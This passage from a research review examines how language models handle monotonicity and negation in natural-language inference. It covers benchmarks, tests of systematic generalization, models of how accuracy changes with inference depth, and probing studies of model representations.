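Basmov and colleagues grouped the items by correct label, not by position, so their scores can't show whether downward items were harder. They did find that models responded to added words regardless of their meaning. Putting "I think" before a premise should cancel an entailment, and "She realized that" should preserve it. On the MED entailment items, ChatGPT answered "entailment" more often after both kinds of phrase, rising from 43% to 60% with phrases like "I think" and to 56% with phrases like "She realized that".

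They then asked ChatGPT to reason in writing before answering. It answered "neutral" more often, which raised its scores where "neutral" was correct and lowered almost all the others, so the main effect was to change its answer bias. In a sample of explanations they read, 47% of the final answers were right, and half of those followed a wrong explanation.

All these scores are for models from 2023 or earlier, so they don't show how current frontier models, or models trained to reason at length, would do on MED or ScoNe.

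### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have also tested newer models on related skills. In *Negation*, Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025) built pairs of hypotheses in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian that differ only in whether the main verb is negated. Each premise entails one hypothesis and contradicts the other, so a model that judges both correctly must give opposite answers. The table shows how often four open models did so, from each model's worst dataset to its best.

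| Model | Pairs given opposite answers |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 38–65% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 70–93% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 49–81% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 79–95% |

Larger models generally did better, though a Mistral model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 12 billion on several datasets. Even the largest Llama model gave the same answer to a sentence and its negation in at least 5% of pairs, so one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong. Opposite answers aren't necessarily right, since a model could get both wrong. The test also doesn't replace words with broader or narrower ones, so a model could do well by detecting negation even if it makes mistakes about such replacements in negated sentences.

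*Uncovering Implicit Bias in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Concept Learning* (Wang, 2025) tested models on quantifiers. Each prompt contained 20 solved examples stating how many objects Alice had out of a total, and whether this was "the desired quantity". The hidden rule was either "more than" or "less than" some fraction, and the model had to classify a new case. In a second condition, the question stated the rule. "More than half" is upward monotone in its verb phrase, and "less than half" is downward monotone.

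| Model | Learned: more than half | Learned: less than half | Stated: more than half | Stated: less than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | 77% | 42% | 84% | 77% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 91% | 44% | 92% | 90% |
| K2, 65 billion | 93% | 78% | 94% | 93% |

The gap was large when these open models had to learn the rule and mostly disappeared when they could read it. Half the correct answers were yes, so a constant answer would have scored 50%. The scores of 42% and 44% therefore suggest that the OLMo models sometimes applied the opposite rule. Wang proposes that "less than" is more complex because it contains a hidden negation. A simpler association between "yes" and large numbers would also favour "more than", and the experiment does not separate these explanations. The experiment tested which meanings the models pick up easily, and they did not have to infer one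 sentence from another. A model that learns "more than" more easily might still know which replacements "less than half" permits.

Hasan and colleagues tested inference directly, with 14,320 prompts about words such as "might", "probably" and "must". Some items involve upward replacement inside "probably", such as inferring that Savir will probably be at the party from the premise that Savir and Ashwin will probably both be there. Only 9 of 29 models had a competence floor above 50%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest, at 67.5%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had 64% and 57%. The researchers switched off written reasoning or set it low where they could, so these figures mostly describe immediate answers.

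Question wording accounts for part of the result. The benchmark includes affirmative and negated forms of each question, and some negated forms are ambiguous in English. Someone who accepts an inference might answer "Does it not follow that…?" with "yes", meaning that it does, but the answer key lists "no". Accuracy on that form was 29%, compared with 49–58% on the other negated forms. In a separate comparison, Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 17.5% when it used "not correct" or "not valid".

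The answer key also wrongly treats a conclusion that does not follow as false, which confuses "neutral" with "contradiction". For example, "Savir might be at the party" leaves open whether he probably will be, but the key requires "yes" to the question "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" Opus 4.7 matched the key on 25% of the negated questions about invalid inferences and 87% of the affirmative ones. The key is sound for questions that ask whether it is valid or invalid to conclude something, and Gemma 4 31B scored 100% on those, after rounding.

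Using only affirmative questions gives a fairer measure and raises the floor to 87% for Opus 4.7 and 98% for Gemma 4 31B, but only to 65% for Sonnet 4.6. Hasan and colleagues report that just 10 of the 29 models exceed 50% even on these questions, so the weaker models do have an answer bias. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted nearly every inference, getting 99.7% of the valid ones right but only 3% of the invalid ones.

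### Changing only the context or only the words

Accuracy on separate items gives only indirect evidence about which part of the input a model responds to. A more direct method changes one part, keeps the rest, and records whether the answer changes. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, did this with NLI-XY, whose items combine a context with a pair of words. For a set of N before-and-after pairs, they calculate

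effect = (number of pairs in which the model's answer changes) / N

They measure this effect for four kinds of change. The last column shows the results for a model that always follows the word relation, assuming that one word in each pair includes the other.

| Part changed | Property that matters | Pairs | Ideal effect | Following the word relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| context | direction changes | 14,270 | 1 | 0 |
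| context | direction stays the same | 20,910 | 0 | 0 |
| words | relation changes | 22,640 | 1 | 1 |
| words | relation stays the same | 25,960 | 0 | 0 |

When the direction or relation changes, the correct label changes too, and the effect on the model's answer measures wanted influence. When the label stays the same, the effect measures unwanted influence from the particular wording. For example, replacing "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women" in "There are no … yet" should not change the answer, because the second term is narrower in both pairs. A model needs good results on both measures, because one that never changes its answer has no unwanted influence but also no wanted influence.

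These are the results for changes to the words:

| Model and training | Wanted | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| BART, MNLI | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| BART, MNLI and HELP | 0.77 | 0.27 |

BERT changed its answer about as often when the answer should have stayed the same as when it should have changed. RoBERTa and BART, two larger transformers, responded more to the relation between the words, and training on HELP improved both measures. The models trained only on large general datasets did poorly when the context changed. RoBERTa trained on MNLI was the least sensitive to changes of direction, although it scored 94% on MNLI. Adding HELP made it one of the two most sensitive but reduced its MNLI accuracy to about 66%. The gain can't come only from learning to always reverse the word relation, because a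 model that always reversed it would ignore the context as completely as one that never did.

In *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models*, an earlier version of this work, Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2023) suspect that RoBERTa follows the word relation whatever the context. They did not measure that shortcut separately. It fits RoBERTa's weak response to context, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that applied it consistently would show almost no unwanted influence from the words, and RoBERTa's was 0.34.

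The estimates measure whether a model's answer changes, not whether it is correct. With two possible labels, a model that changes its answer when the label changes got either both items right or both wrong. A wanted effect of 0.75 therefore means that it got both right in at most 75% of pairs. A model can also produce a wanted effect by using a shortcut, such as reacting to the word "no" without working out what it governs. Finally, the replacement contexts are whole new sentences. One pair goes from "You can't live without fruit" to "All fruit study English", which changes the topic and plausibility as well as the direction.

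### What correct answers leave undecided

Different procedures can get a perfect score on ScoNe. She et al. describe two short programs that label every example correctly. One counts the negations that govern the word and reverses the word relation if there is exactly one. The other checks separately whether the first and the second negation govern the word, and reverses the relation if exactly one of them does. A ScoNe score therefore can't show which program a model resembles, or whether it resembles either.

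Both programs would also fail on a sentence with three governing negations. Three reversals leave the word in a downward position, so the relation should reverse. The program that checks two negations would find that both govern the word and leave the relation unchanged. The counting program would also leave it unchanged, because it reverses the relation only when the count is one.

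## Testing on new combinations and greater depth

ScoNe's sentences have at most two negations, so it cannot test whether a model handles three correctly. Researchers keep some combinations out of the training data, or test on sentences that nest more deeply than any the model was trained on, to tell whether it has learned a general procedure or one that only works on familiar cases.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, describe a tiny language with two names, a and b, and one relation, R. It has four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The simplest way to handle them is a list with four entries. A speaker who memorised the list would behave just like one who understood the names and the relation. The two would differ only if someone added a third name, c, because the list has no entry for sentences such as cRa.

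### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that anyone who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also seems to understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", and they wanted to explain why.

A symbolic system represents "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as a formula such as I(a, b, c), with one symbol for the relation and one for each person. A system that can build this formula can also build I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann", because it uses the same symbols. To infer "Someone introduced Bill to Claire", the system replaces the symbol for Ann, and the same step works whoever that symbol stands for. A neural network could instead represent the whole sentence as a pattern of activity with no separate part for Ann, so nothing guarantees that it can represent the rearranged sentence.

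The argument is about what each kind of system does by default. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically by implementing a symbolic system. One can also design a symbolic system that allows Ann only in the first position. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that this takes an extra restriction, whereas a network takes extra work to make systematic. They note that Paul Smolensky, one of the main defenders of networks, conceded this point and proposed a special kind of network that binds each word to its role.

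A test on held-out combinations addresses the narrower question of whether a particular trained network behaves systematically. In 1994 Robert Hadley distinguished three grades of systematic behaviour, based on what the training data contained. Vegner and colleagues use his grades to classify current benchmarks. In these examples, "Cara" is the word under test.

| Grade | What training included | Test sentence |
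|---|---|---|
| weak | "Cara" as an object, but never with "Ann" as the subject | Ann thanked Cara |
| quasi | "Cara" as an object in simple sentences, and other sentences with embedded clauses | Ben saw the girl who thanked Cara |
| strong | "Cara" only as a subject | Ann thanked Cara |

The same test sentence can therefore require weak or strong systematicity, depending on the training data. Vegner and colleagues find that many benchmarks test only the weaker grades, although strong systematicity is closest to what people can do.

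### Does Lake and Baroni's network meet the challenge?

In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* that a standard transformer could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with the right training. Their task uses small artificial languages whose words stand for coloured discs or for operations on them. If "fep" means a red disc and "blicket" means "repeat three times", then "fep blicket" means three red discs. In each problem, the network receives some translated examples and must translate a new string. The meanings change from problem to problem, so the network must infer them from the examples. Lake and Baroni call this training method meta-learning for compositionality.

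Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked how new the test languages were. They found that 179 of the 200 validation languages used a combination of operations that also occurred among the 100,000 training languages, if one ignores which word stands for which colour or operation. They also ran the trained network ten times on every query, and on its three worst languages it was right 41%, 52% and 54% of the time. In the worst, it often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

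Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had reported as perfectly systematic. They kept the example strings and generated 100 new queries, then tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment and 25 under none. On the other 24, its success depended on the assignment, even though the assignment should make no difference.

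One of the difficult queries has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is a colour that the examples show only on its own. The correct answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. The network got this right in 46% of cases, ranging from 16% when the held-out colour was yellow to 62% when it was green. Lake suggested shuffling the order of the examples, which raised the figure to 64%. The string is ambiguous, and a second reading explains some of the errors. But even if both readings count as correct, the scores are only 70% without shuffling and 86% with it.

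The network also failed to learn rules that differed slightly from those in its training, such as repeating a disc nine times or only once. Lake and Baroni's setup limits outputs to eight discs, which might excuse the failure with nine but not with one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network on shorter and longer rules but none of length four, it could not reliably apply a rule of length four.

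These results refute the claim of perfect systematicity for this network. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the same queries, so the results don't show how people would do on them. They also leave open whether another training method would work. The critics differ on what success would prove. Woydt and colleagues accept that a training method that reliably produced compositional abilities would contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Goodale and Mascarenhas want an explanation of why the method guarantees systematicity, which in their view good behaviour alone would not provide.

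### When is a generalization test fair?

Failure on a held-out combination counts against a model only if the training data determined the right answer. Early work on natural logic ran into this problem. In 2015 Samuel Bowman and colleagues trained recursive neural networks on natural logic. These networks follow a sentence's structure, using the same learned function at each step to combine the vectors for two parts into a vector for the whole. Later researchers cite the results as evidence that networks can generalise to unseen words and lengths. Sara Veldhoen and Willem Zuidema replied in 2018 that networks trained on the same tasks had not found the kind of global solution expected if they had really learned natural logic. Among other things, they tested whether a network could recognise De Morgan's laws without having seen that pattern in training.

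In *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue that the De Morgan test was unfair and propose a standard for fairness. They describe a simple learner that is given the structure of each sentence and the correct result at every step. It records each function's output for each input and looks up those records to handle a new sentence. A training set is fair if this learner, after training on it, would get every test item right. The training data must therefore include every function with every input it can receive, but need not include every sentence.

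Their smallest example has eight formulas built from T (true), F (false), "not" and ⇒. The symbol ⇒ means "if … then", and a statement of this form is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false.

| Training | Test |
|---|---|
| T ⇒ F | T ⇒ not T |
| T ⇒ not F | T ⇒ T |
| F ⇒ not T | F ⇒ not F |
| F ⇒ T | F ⇒ F |

The test formula "T ⇒ not T" is a new combination of parts that appear in the training formulas. The third training formula shows that "not T" is false, and the first shows what ⇒ returns when its left side is true and its right side is false. Half of the formulas are therefore enough to determine the other half.

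The same standard applies to the items about Nora. Suppose a test asks whether "Nora did not buy a computer" entails "Nora did not buy a laptop". The training data can leave out every negated sentence about laptops and computers, as long as it shows how the two words relate in sentences without "not" and how "not" affects both broader and narrower replacements of other words. If every negated training item replaced a word with a narrower one, a model could get those items right by answering "entailment" whenever "not" appears.

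Geiger and colleagues then built a much larger fair test. Its sentences have up to nine parts, including two quantifiers from "every", "some", "no" and "not every", and the grammar allows more than 10²⁶ sentence pairs. The content words in matching positions are either identical or unrelated, so the difficulty comes from quantifiers, negation and modifiers. They trained six kinds of network on 500,000 pairs. To keep the test fair, they also trained the networks to predict the relations between matching phrases inside each pair.

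| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| average of word vectors | 88% | 54% |
| tree network, each sentence separate | 67% | 54% |
| LSTM, which reads words in order | 98% | 53% |
| LSTM with attention | 74% | 47% |
| tree network, both sentences aligned | 99.7% | 80% |
| the same, with a richer combining function | 99.9% | 90% |

The three labels were equally common, so guessing would score 33%. In these data, an entailment always has an even number of negative words across the two sentences, and a contradiction always has an odd number. A rule that answers "entailment" for even counts and "contradiction" for odd ones would therefore score 67%, missing only the neutral pairs. The first four networks scored above chance but below this rule, so their scores are no evidence of composition.

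The two aligned networks beat it with help from their structure, which pairs each phrase in the premise with its counterpart in the hypothesis and combines the pairs step by step, as natural logic does. Their success shows that a network can learn the individual steps when its designers supply the arrangement, though one of the two still gave widely varying results between runs. None of the six networks tested was a transformer, and all six failed without the training on intermediate relations. That version of the test is unfair by Geiger and colleagues' own standard, so the failures are weak evidence about the networks.

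### Invented words and unseen pairings

*Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) held out nouns and verbs but kept the function words familiar. A reader can tell that "All Jabberwocks flug" contradicts "Some Jabberwocks don't flug" without knowing what either invented word means. A model that has learned "all", "some" and "don't" from many other sentences should be able to do the same.

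They generated sentences from an artificial language with a quantifier, a noun and a verb, plus optional modifiers and negation. The nouns and verbs came in blocks of six each, ordered from narrow to broad. Words from different blocks never occurred in the same pair, but the function words occurred with all of them. To see whether more varied evidence about the function words helped, they used one training set with 20 blocks and about 52,000 pairs, and another with 185 blocks and about 479,000 pairs. The test used 20 new blocks.

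Goodwin and colleagues conclude that some of the networks were very accurate on new sentences with familiar words but did not treat the function words consistently. They suggest that these networks made the meaning of a word like "some" depend too much on the words around it. The networks were fairly simple and date from before transformers became standard, so the finding doesn't carry over directly to current models, but it shows that a network can be highly accurate on a random held-out sample and still fail in this way.

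*Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) held out pairings of quantifiers and replacements instead of words. It used eight quantifiers, four upward and four downward, and seven kinds of replacement, such as exchanging "dogs" for "animals" or dropping an adjective, which makes 56 pairings. The smallest training set showed one quantifier with every kind of replacement and every quantifier with one kind of replacement. That covered 14 pairings and left 42 for testing. For example, a model might learn that dropping "small" makes a phrase broader, because "Some small dogs ran" implies "Some dogs ran", and that "no" is downward, because "No animals ran" implies "No dogs ran". It would then have to combine the two to infer "No small dogs ran" from "No dogs ran".

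BERT scored about 75% on the unseen pairings, while two LSTM networks stayed near the chance level of 50%. After Yanaka and colleagues added one upward and one downward quantifier with all seven kinds of replacement, BERT scored 100%. BERT succeeded on new combinations, but its success depended on sentence structure. Every model's accuracy fell when an adverb came first, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", or when the replacement was in the object, although neither change affects the inference. The researchers suspect that the models relied on how the two sentences began.

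Sentences with two quantifiers were even harder. The models were trained on some combinations in sentences like "Some animals that chased no dogs ran" and then tested on quantifiers they had seen only in simple sentences. BERT scored slightly above chance and the other two at or below it, and adding more combinations to the training data did not help.

### How accuracy should fall with depth

A model that tracks direction correctly might still make occasional mistakes, which matter more in sentences with many reversing words. Suppose a sentence has n reversing words above the edited word, and the model misses each one independently with probability e. Two misses cancel out, so the final direction is right whenever the number of misses is even.

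Let Pₙ be the probability that the direction is right after n reversing words. There are two ways for this to happen. The direction was right before the last word and the model noticed that word, or the direction was wrong and the model missed the word:

Pₙ = (1 − e)Pₙ₋₁ + e(1 − Pₙ₋₁)

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives Pₙ − ½ = (1 − 2e)(Pₙ₋₁ − ½), so each reversing word shrinks the distance from chance by the same factor. With no reversing words the direction is certainly right, so P₀ = 1 and

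Pₙ = (1 + (1 − 2e)ⁿ) / 2

For e = 0.05 and n = 4, this is (1 + 0.9⁴)/2 = 0.828. The table compares this curve with two others. One is for a task where every step must succeed, so accuracy is (1 − e)ⁿ. The other is for a shortcut that counts at most two reversing words and ignores the rest.

| Reversing words | Misses can cancel | Every step must succeed | Notices at most two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 100% |
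| 2 | 90.5% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 3 | 86.5% | 85.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 100% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 77.4% | 0% |
| 10 | 67.4% | 59.9% | 100% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 35.8% | 100% |

The shortcut is always right with up to two reversing words. Beyond two, it is always wrong for odd numbers and always right for even numbers, because an even number of ignored reversals cancels out. Its average accuracy beyond two words is therefore about 50%, which looks like guessing, so a test should report accuracy for each number of reversing words.

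The difference between the first two curves is the share of items that a model gets right only because its misses cancel. This share is about 1 percentage point with four reversing words and 20 points with twenty, where more than a third of the right answers would come from a faulty calculation. If a model also mistakes the word relation with probability r, that error can cancel too, and accuracy becomes (1 + (1 − 2r)(1 − 2e)ⁿ)/2.

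In Yanaka and colleagues' experiments on depth, accuracy collapsed rather than declining gradually. They trained models on sentences up to two or three levels deep and tested them on sentences up to five levels deep. Each level adds a quantifier whose direction the model could get wrong. Random guessing scores 50%.

| BERT's training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
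| depths 1 and 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 55% | 50% |
| depths 1 to 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 78% | 54% |
| depth 3 only | 50% | 50% | 100% | not tested | not tested |

Small independent errors at each level cannot explain the first row. BERT's accuracy at depth 2 rounds to 100.0%, so its error rate is at most about 0.025% per level, which would still leave it about 99.9% accurate at depth 5. The depth at which accuracy dropped also changed with the training data. BERT scored 75% at depth 3 when trained on depths 1 and 2, and 100% when training included depth 3. The intermediate scores are averages over five runs with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so some runs generalised one level further much better than others.

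The last row is the clearest evidence against a compositional procedure. A model that worked out the direction step by step through three levels would also be able to do it for one. BERT trained only on depth 3 was perfect at that depth but at chance on simpler sentences. An LSTM designed to follow sentence structure behaved the same way, although it did better than BERT one level beyond its training, scoring 86% at depth 3.

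The answer key treats "few" as downward in the noun place, which is disputed. This choice could explain some errors, but not a fall from 100% to 50% between depths that use the same eight quantifiers.

It is uncertain how well real models fit the smooth curves. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose that an ideal reasoning model's accuracy falls exponentially with the number of steps, as in the column where every step must succeed. They tested ten models that write out their reasoning, using 40 question templates, each with 30 versions that apply the same operation from 1 to 30 times. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of steps grew, with rank correlations between −0.87 and −0.98. But any steady decline produces a strong rank correlation, so these correlations don't show that the decline is exponential.

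Another of their experiments tested the independence assumption more directly. If errors are independent, a model that gets one question right 80% of the time and an unrelated one right 70% of the time should get both right 56% of the time when asked them together. All ten models differed substantially from this prediction. The depth formula's assumption of independent errors is therefore best treated as a reference point, and a model's actual errors may cluster on particular words or sentence types.

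### Nested sentences and newer models

Depth can also make a sentence hard to parse. One of Yanaka and colleagues' depth-4 premises begins "Less than three tigers which accepted several rabbits that loved several foxes" and ends, after another clause, with "cleaned dawdled". The average premise length rises from about 5 words at depth 1 to 17 at depth 4. A model could fail on such items because it matches verbs to the wrong nouns, even if it handles reversals correctly.

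Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested parsing separately. They wrote 360 centre-embedded sentences with one to six levels of embedding. In these sentences, each clause sits in the middle of another, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed". Half describe plausible events, and half pair nouns with implausible actions, such as a mailman seating a waiter. Questions such as "What did the cat do?" and "Who chased the cat?" test whether a model has matched nouns with verbs.

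Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from about 80% accuracy at level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6. The decline was roughly linear, with no sudden collapse, but the average conceals two different patterns. These are Claude's scores on the easiest questions:

| Level | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
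|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% | 99.5% | 93% |
| 4 | 87% | 53% | 97% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

When Claude answered immediately, it did almost as well on plausible sentences at level 6 as at level 2, but its score on implausible ones nearly halved. This suggests that it increasingly relied on how likely the events were. Writing out its reasoning removed most of the gap on these questions. On the hardest questions, which ask about chains of causes and consequences, writing out its reasoning raised Claude's level-6 scores from 16–18% to about 60%.

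Plausibility may not account for the whole gap. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences freely, whereas a program made the implausible ones by swapping verbs, which produced strings such as "trumpeted at echolocated roared", so the two sets also differ in vocabulary. The comparison with people is also too small to support firm conclusions, with three participants for each of eight sentences. Their accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 83% at level 1 to 39% at level 3, then rose to 72% at level 4.

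*Faith and Fate* (2023), an older and much-cited study of depth by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, examined the limits of transformers on compositional tasks, including mathematical operations. Madhusudan and colleagues object that such tasks mix knowledge of a subject with the ability to process structure. The results of *Faith and Fate* are also historical, since they describe models from before the current generation learned to reason at length. The models that Madhusudan and colleagues tested are from late 2024 and 2025, and Claude's improvement with reasoning shows how quickly a limit found when models answer immediately can become out of date.

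Researchers testing natural logic at depth can control for parsing in two ways. They can ask the model who did what in the same sentences, and they can include sentences of equal length and depth whose quantifiers don't reverse the direction of entailment. A model that fails only when there are reversals has trouble tracking that direction. A model that fails on all the deep sentences probably has trouble with parsing or length.

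### What can be held out from a model that has read the web

BERT was pretrained on a large amount of text before Yanaka and colleagues trained it on their items, so they could control only the last part of its training. Current language models are trained on far more text. Vegner and colleagues conclude that strong systematicity is difficult to test in such models, because researchers don't know which words appeared in which positions in the training data.

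Invented words are a partial solution. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes how to make test sentences by replacing the content words of real sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but have no meaning. The pseudowords came from a database of 358,534 one-syllable candidates, from which another researcher had selected and checked the most plausible. Taking words from such a source, or generating new ones, is better than reusing "wug", "dax" and "blicket", which appear in many published experiments.

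Invented nouns have no known relation to each other, so a test writer must supply one. The writer can do this without a definition by adding or removing an adjective. "No blick without a red dax sneezed" entails "No blick without a dax sneezed", whatever blicks and daxes are, because "dax" is in an upward position and a red dax is a dax. Such items prevent a model from relying on facts about the nouns. But the function words are still familiar, and a model may have read many sentences of the form "No … without a …".

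Rare combinations of function words address that gap. Madhusudan and colleagues chose centre-embedding partly because studies of real text rarely find it more than a few levels deep. If a model's developers have published its training data, researchers can search it for the exact pattern they plan to test. Finding no match rules out simple copying, but the model may still have seen a very similar pattern, so rarity is weaker evidence than a controlled split.

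Full control over what a model has seen requires training it from scratch on known data. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) did this in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, using commands such as "squat twice and crawl left", which a network had to translate into a sequence of actions. The commands used eight verbs. For a given conjunction, one verb never appeared in one of the two clauses during training but always appeared there in the test.

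They then varied how evenly the verbs were distributed in the other clause, measured by entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Here p(v) is the share of training examples in which the verb v appears in that clause. H is 0 if the same verb always appears and reaches its maximum of 3 if all eight verbs are equally common. At H = 0, a language with only one conjunction would be unfair in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because the verb and the conjunction would always occur together and no learner could tell what each contributed. Wold and colleagues therefore used two conjunctions, "and" and "after".

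Ordinary transformers did poorly when H was 1 and almost perfectly when it was 3. At H = 2, a transformer scored close to 100% if all eight verbs appeared in the clause at unequal rates, but about 80% if only four appeared, equally often. The number of different training examples mattered much less, since 3,000 gave about the same accuracy as 6,000. A network with a built-in rule that verbs are interchangeable succeeded at every level, so even the hardest version was solvable.

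These models had at most a few million parameters, and their task was translation into actions, not inference. But the method would work for natural logic. Researchers could train a model on text in which "without" never appears under "no", vary how many other reversing words appear under "no", and test the model on "No student without a laptop passed". They would then control the data on which the model's success depended.

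## Looking for the intermediate results inside a model

A model may succeed on new combinations without computing natural logic's two intermediate results, the direction of the position and the relation between the exchanged words. Researchers usually look for these results with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's vectors.

### Training a probe and checking it

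Probing for direction takes four steps:

1. Collect sentences labelled with the direction at the edited word.
2. Run the model on each sentence and save its vector at a chosen word and layer. The model's own parameters stay fixed.
3. Train the probe on some of the saved vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and answers "downward" if the total passes a threshold.
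4. Test the probe on vectors from other sentences, and repeat for other words and layers.

A high score can mean that the vectors contain the property, or that the probe has memorised which words go with which label. Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to tell these apart in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Their main task was to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word had the same random label wherever it occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising. Their measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

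| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe has enough capacity to learn almost any labelling of the words, so its score of 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. A control task also has to be solvable by the shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes on vectors from written reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe could score well there by recognising a vector's position in the reasoning, so one control gave all vectors at the same position the same random label.

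Another safeguard is to keep training and test material apart. If "Nora did not buy a __" occurs in both, a probe can memorise that this context is downward. For word relations, separating the pairs is not enough, because a probe trained on "dog" with "animal" can learn that "animal" is the broader word and apply this to "cat" with "animal". Keeping each word in only one of the two sets prevents this.

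### What probes find in NLI models

Rozanova and colleagues built NLI-XY for probing, so that neither property can be predicted from the other. They joined the final-layer vectors of the two exchanged words and trained 20 linear probes of varying complexity for each property. They trained on only 30% of the data and tested on 50%, because a property that a probe can learn from few examples must be easy to read from the vectors.

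The table gives the accuracy of the most selective probe and the model's accuracy on the NLI-XY items. Always choosing the most common option would score 51% for direction and 40% for the word relation, which has three options.

| Model and training | Direction | Word relation | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, MNLI | 59% | 84% | 59% |
| RoBERTa, MNLI and HELP | 84% | 76% | 81% |
| BART, MNLI | 70% | 64% | 61% |
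| BART, MNLI and HELP | 73% | 70% | 79% |
| BERT, SNLI | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| BERT, SNLI and HELP | 73% | 51% | 45% |

RoBERTa fits the theory best. With standard training, the word relation was easy to read from its vectors but the direction was hard to read, and its errors showed that it treated downward contexts as upward. After extra training on HELP's monotonicity pairs, the direction became readable and the answers improved. Rozanova and colleagues conclude that representing the direction explicitly seems crucial.

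The other two models support that conclusion less well. Training on HELP raised the accuracy of BART's answers by 19 points but the accuracy of the direction probe by only 3. The probe could read the direction as well in BERT as in the HELP-trained BART, yet BERT's answers were poor. BERT's weak score for the word relation might explain this, because a correct answer needs both the direction and the relation.

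The results also depend on which vector is probed. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), a later study, probed the vector of the start marker, which the answer layer receives. The probes read the direction from it with 75% accuracy in standard RoBERTa and 88% after training on HELP. The gap between the two models was thus about 12 points at the start marker, compared with 25 at the exchanged words, though the probes also differed. Both studies used only the final layer, so they can't show whether the direction is easier to read in earlier layers.

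### Teaching models to classify contexts

In an earlier experiment, Rozanova and colleagues tried to teach models the direction explicitly. They replaced the edited noun in HELP's sentences with "x", as in "There is no time for x", and fine-tuned models to label each context upward or downward. On contexts that weren't in the training data, every model scored between 96 and 98 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The models could therefore learn the task, but because fine-tuning changes a model, they may not have represented the direction beforehand. They might also have learned to look for words such as "no" and "every".

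The researchers then trained these models on HELP's inference pairs and compared them with models that had seen only the pairs. These are the scores on MED:

| Model and extra training | Upward items | Downward items |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, pairs | 43% | 72% |
| BERT, contexts then pairs | 33% | 87% |
| RoBERTa, pairs | 64% | 86% |
| RoBERTa, contexts then pairs | 65% | 85% |

BERT's overall score on MED rose from 60% to 66%, mostly because MED has more downward items. The average of its upward and downward scores rose by only 2 points, and the pattern suggests that BERT became more likely to reverse the word relation regardless of context. RoBERTa hardly changed on MED, although it improved from 96% to 98% on MoNLI. Evidently, being able to classify contexts almost perfectly did little to help either model judge the harder inferences.

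### Do models link direction with "any"?

*Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (Jumelet, Denić and colleagues, 2021) tested whether small LSTM networks trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text link downward environments with words such as "any" and "ever". The study used nine kinds of environment, each with a downward and an upward version, such as "A lady rarely" and "A lady sometimes". A linear probe on the vector just before "any" or "ever" would appear told the two versions apart with 97% accuracy. When the researchers left one kind of environment out of its training, the probe's accuracy on that kind ranged from 66% to 97%.

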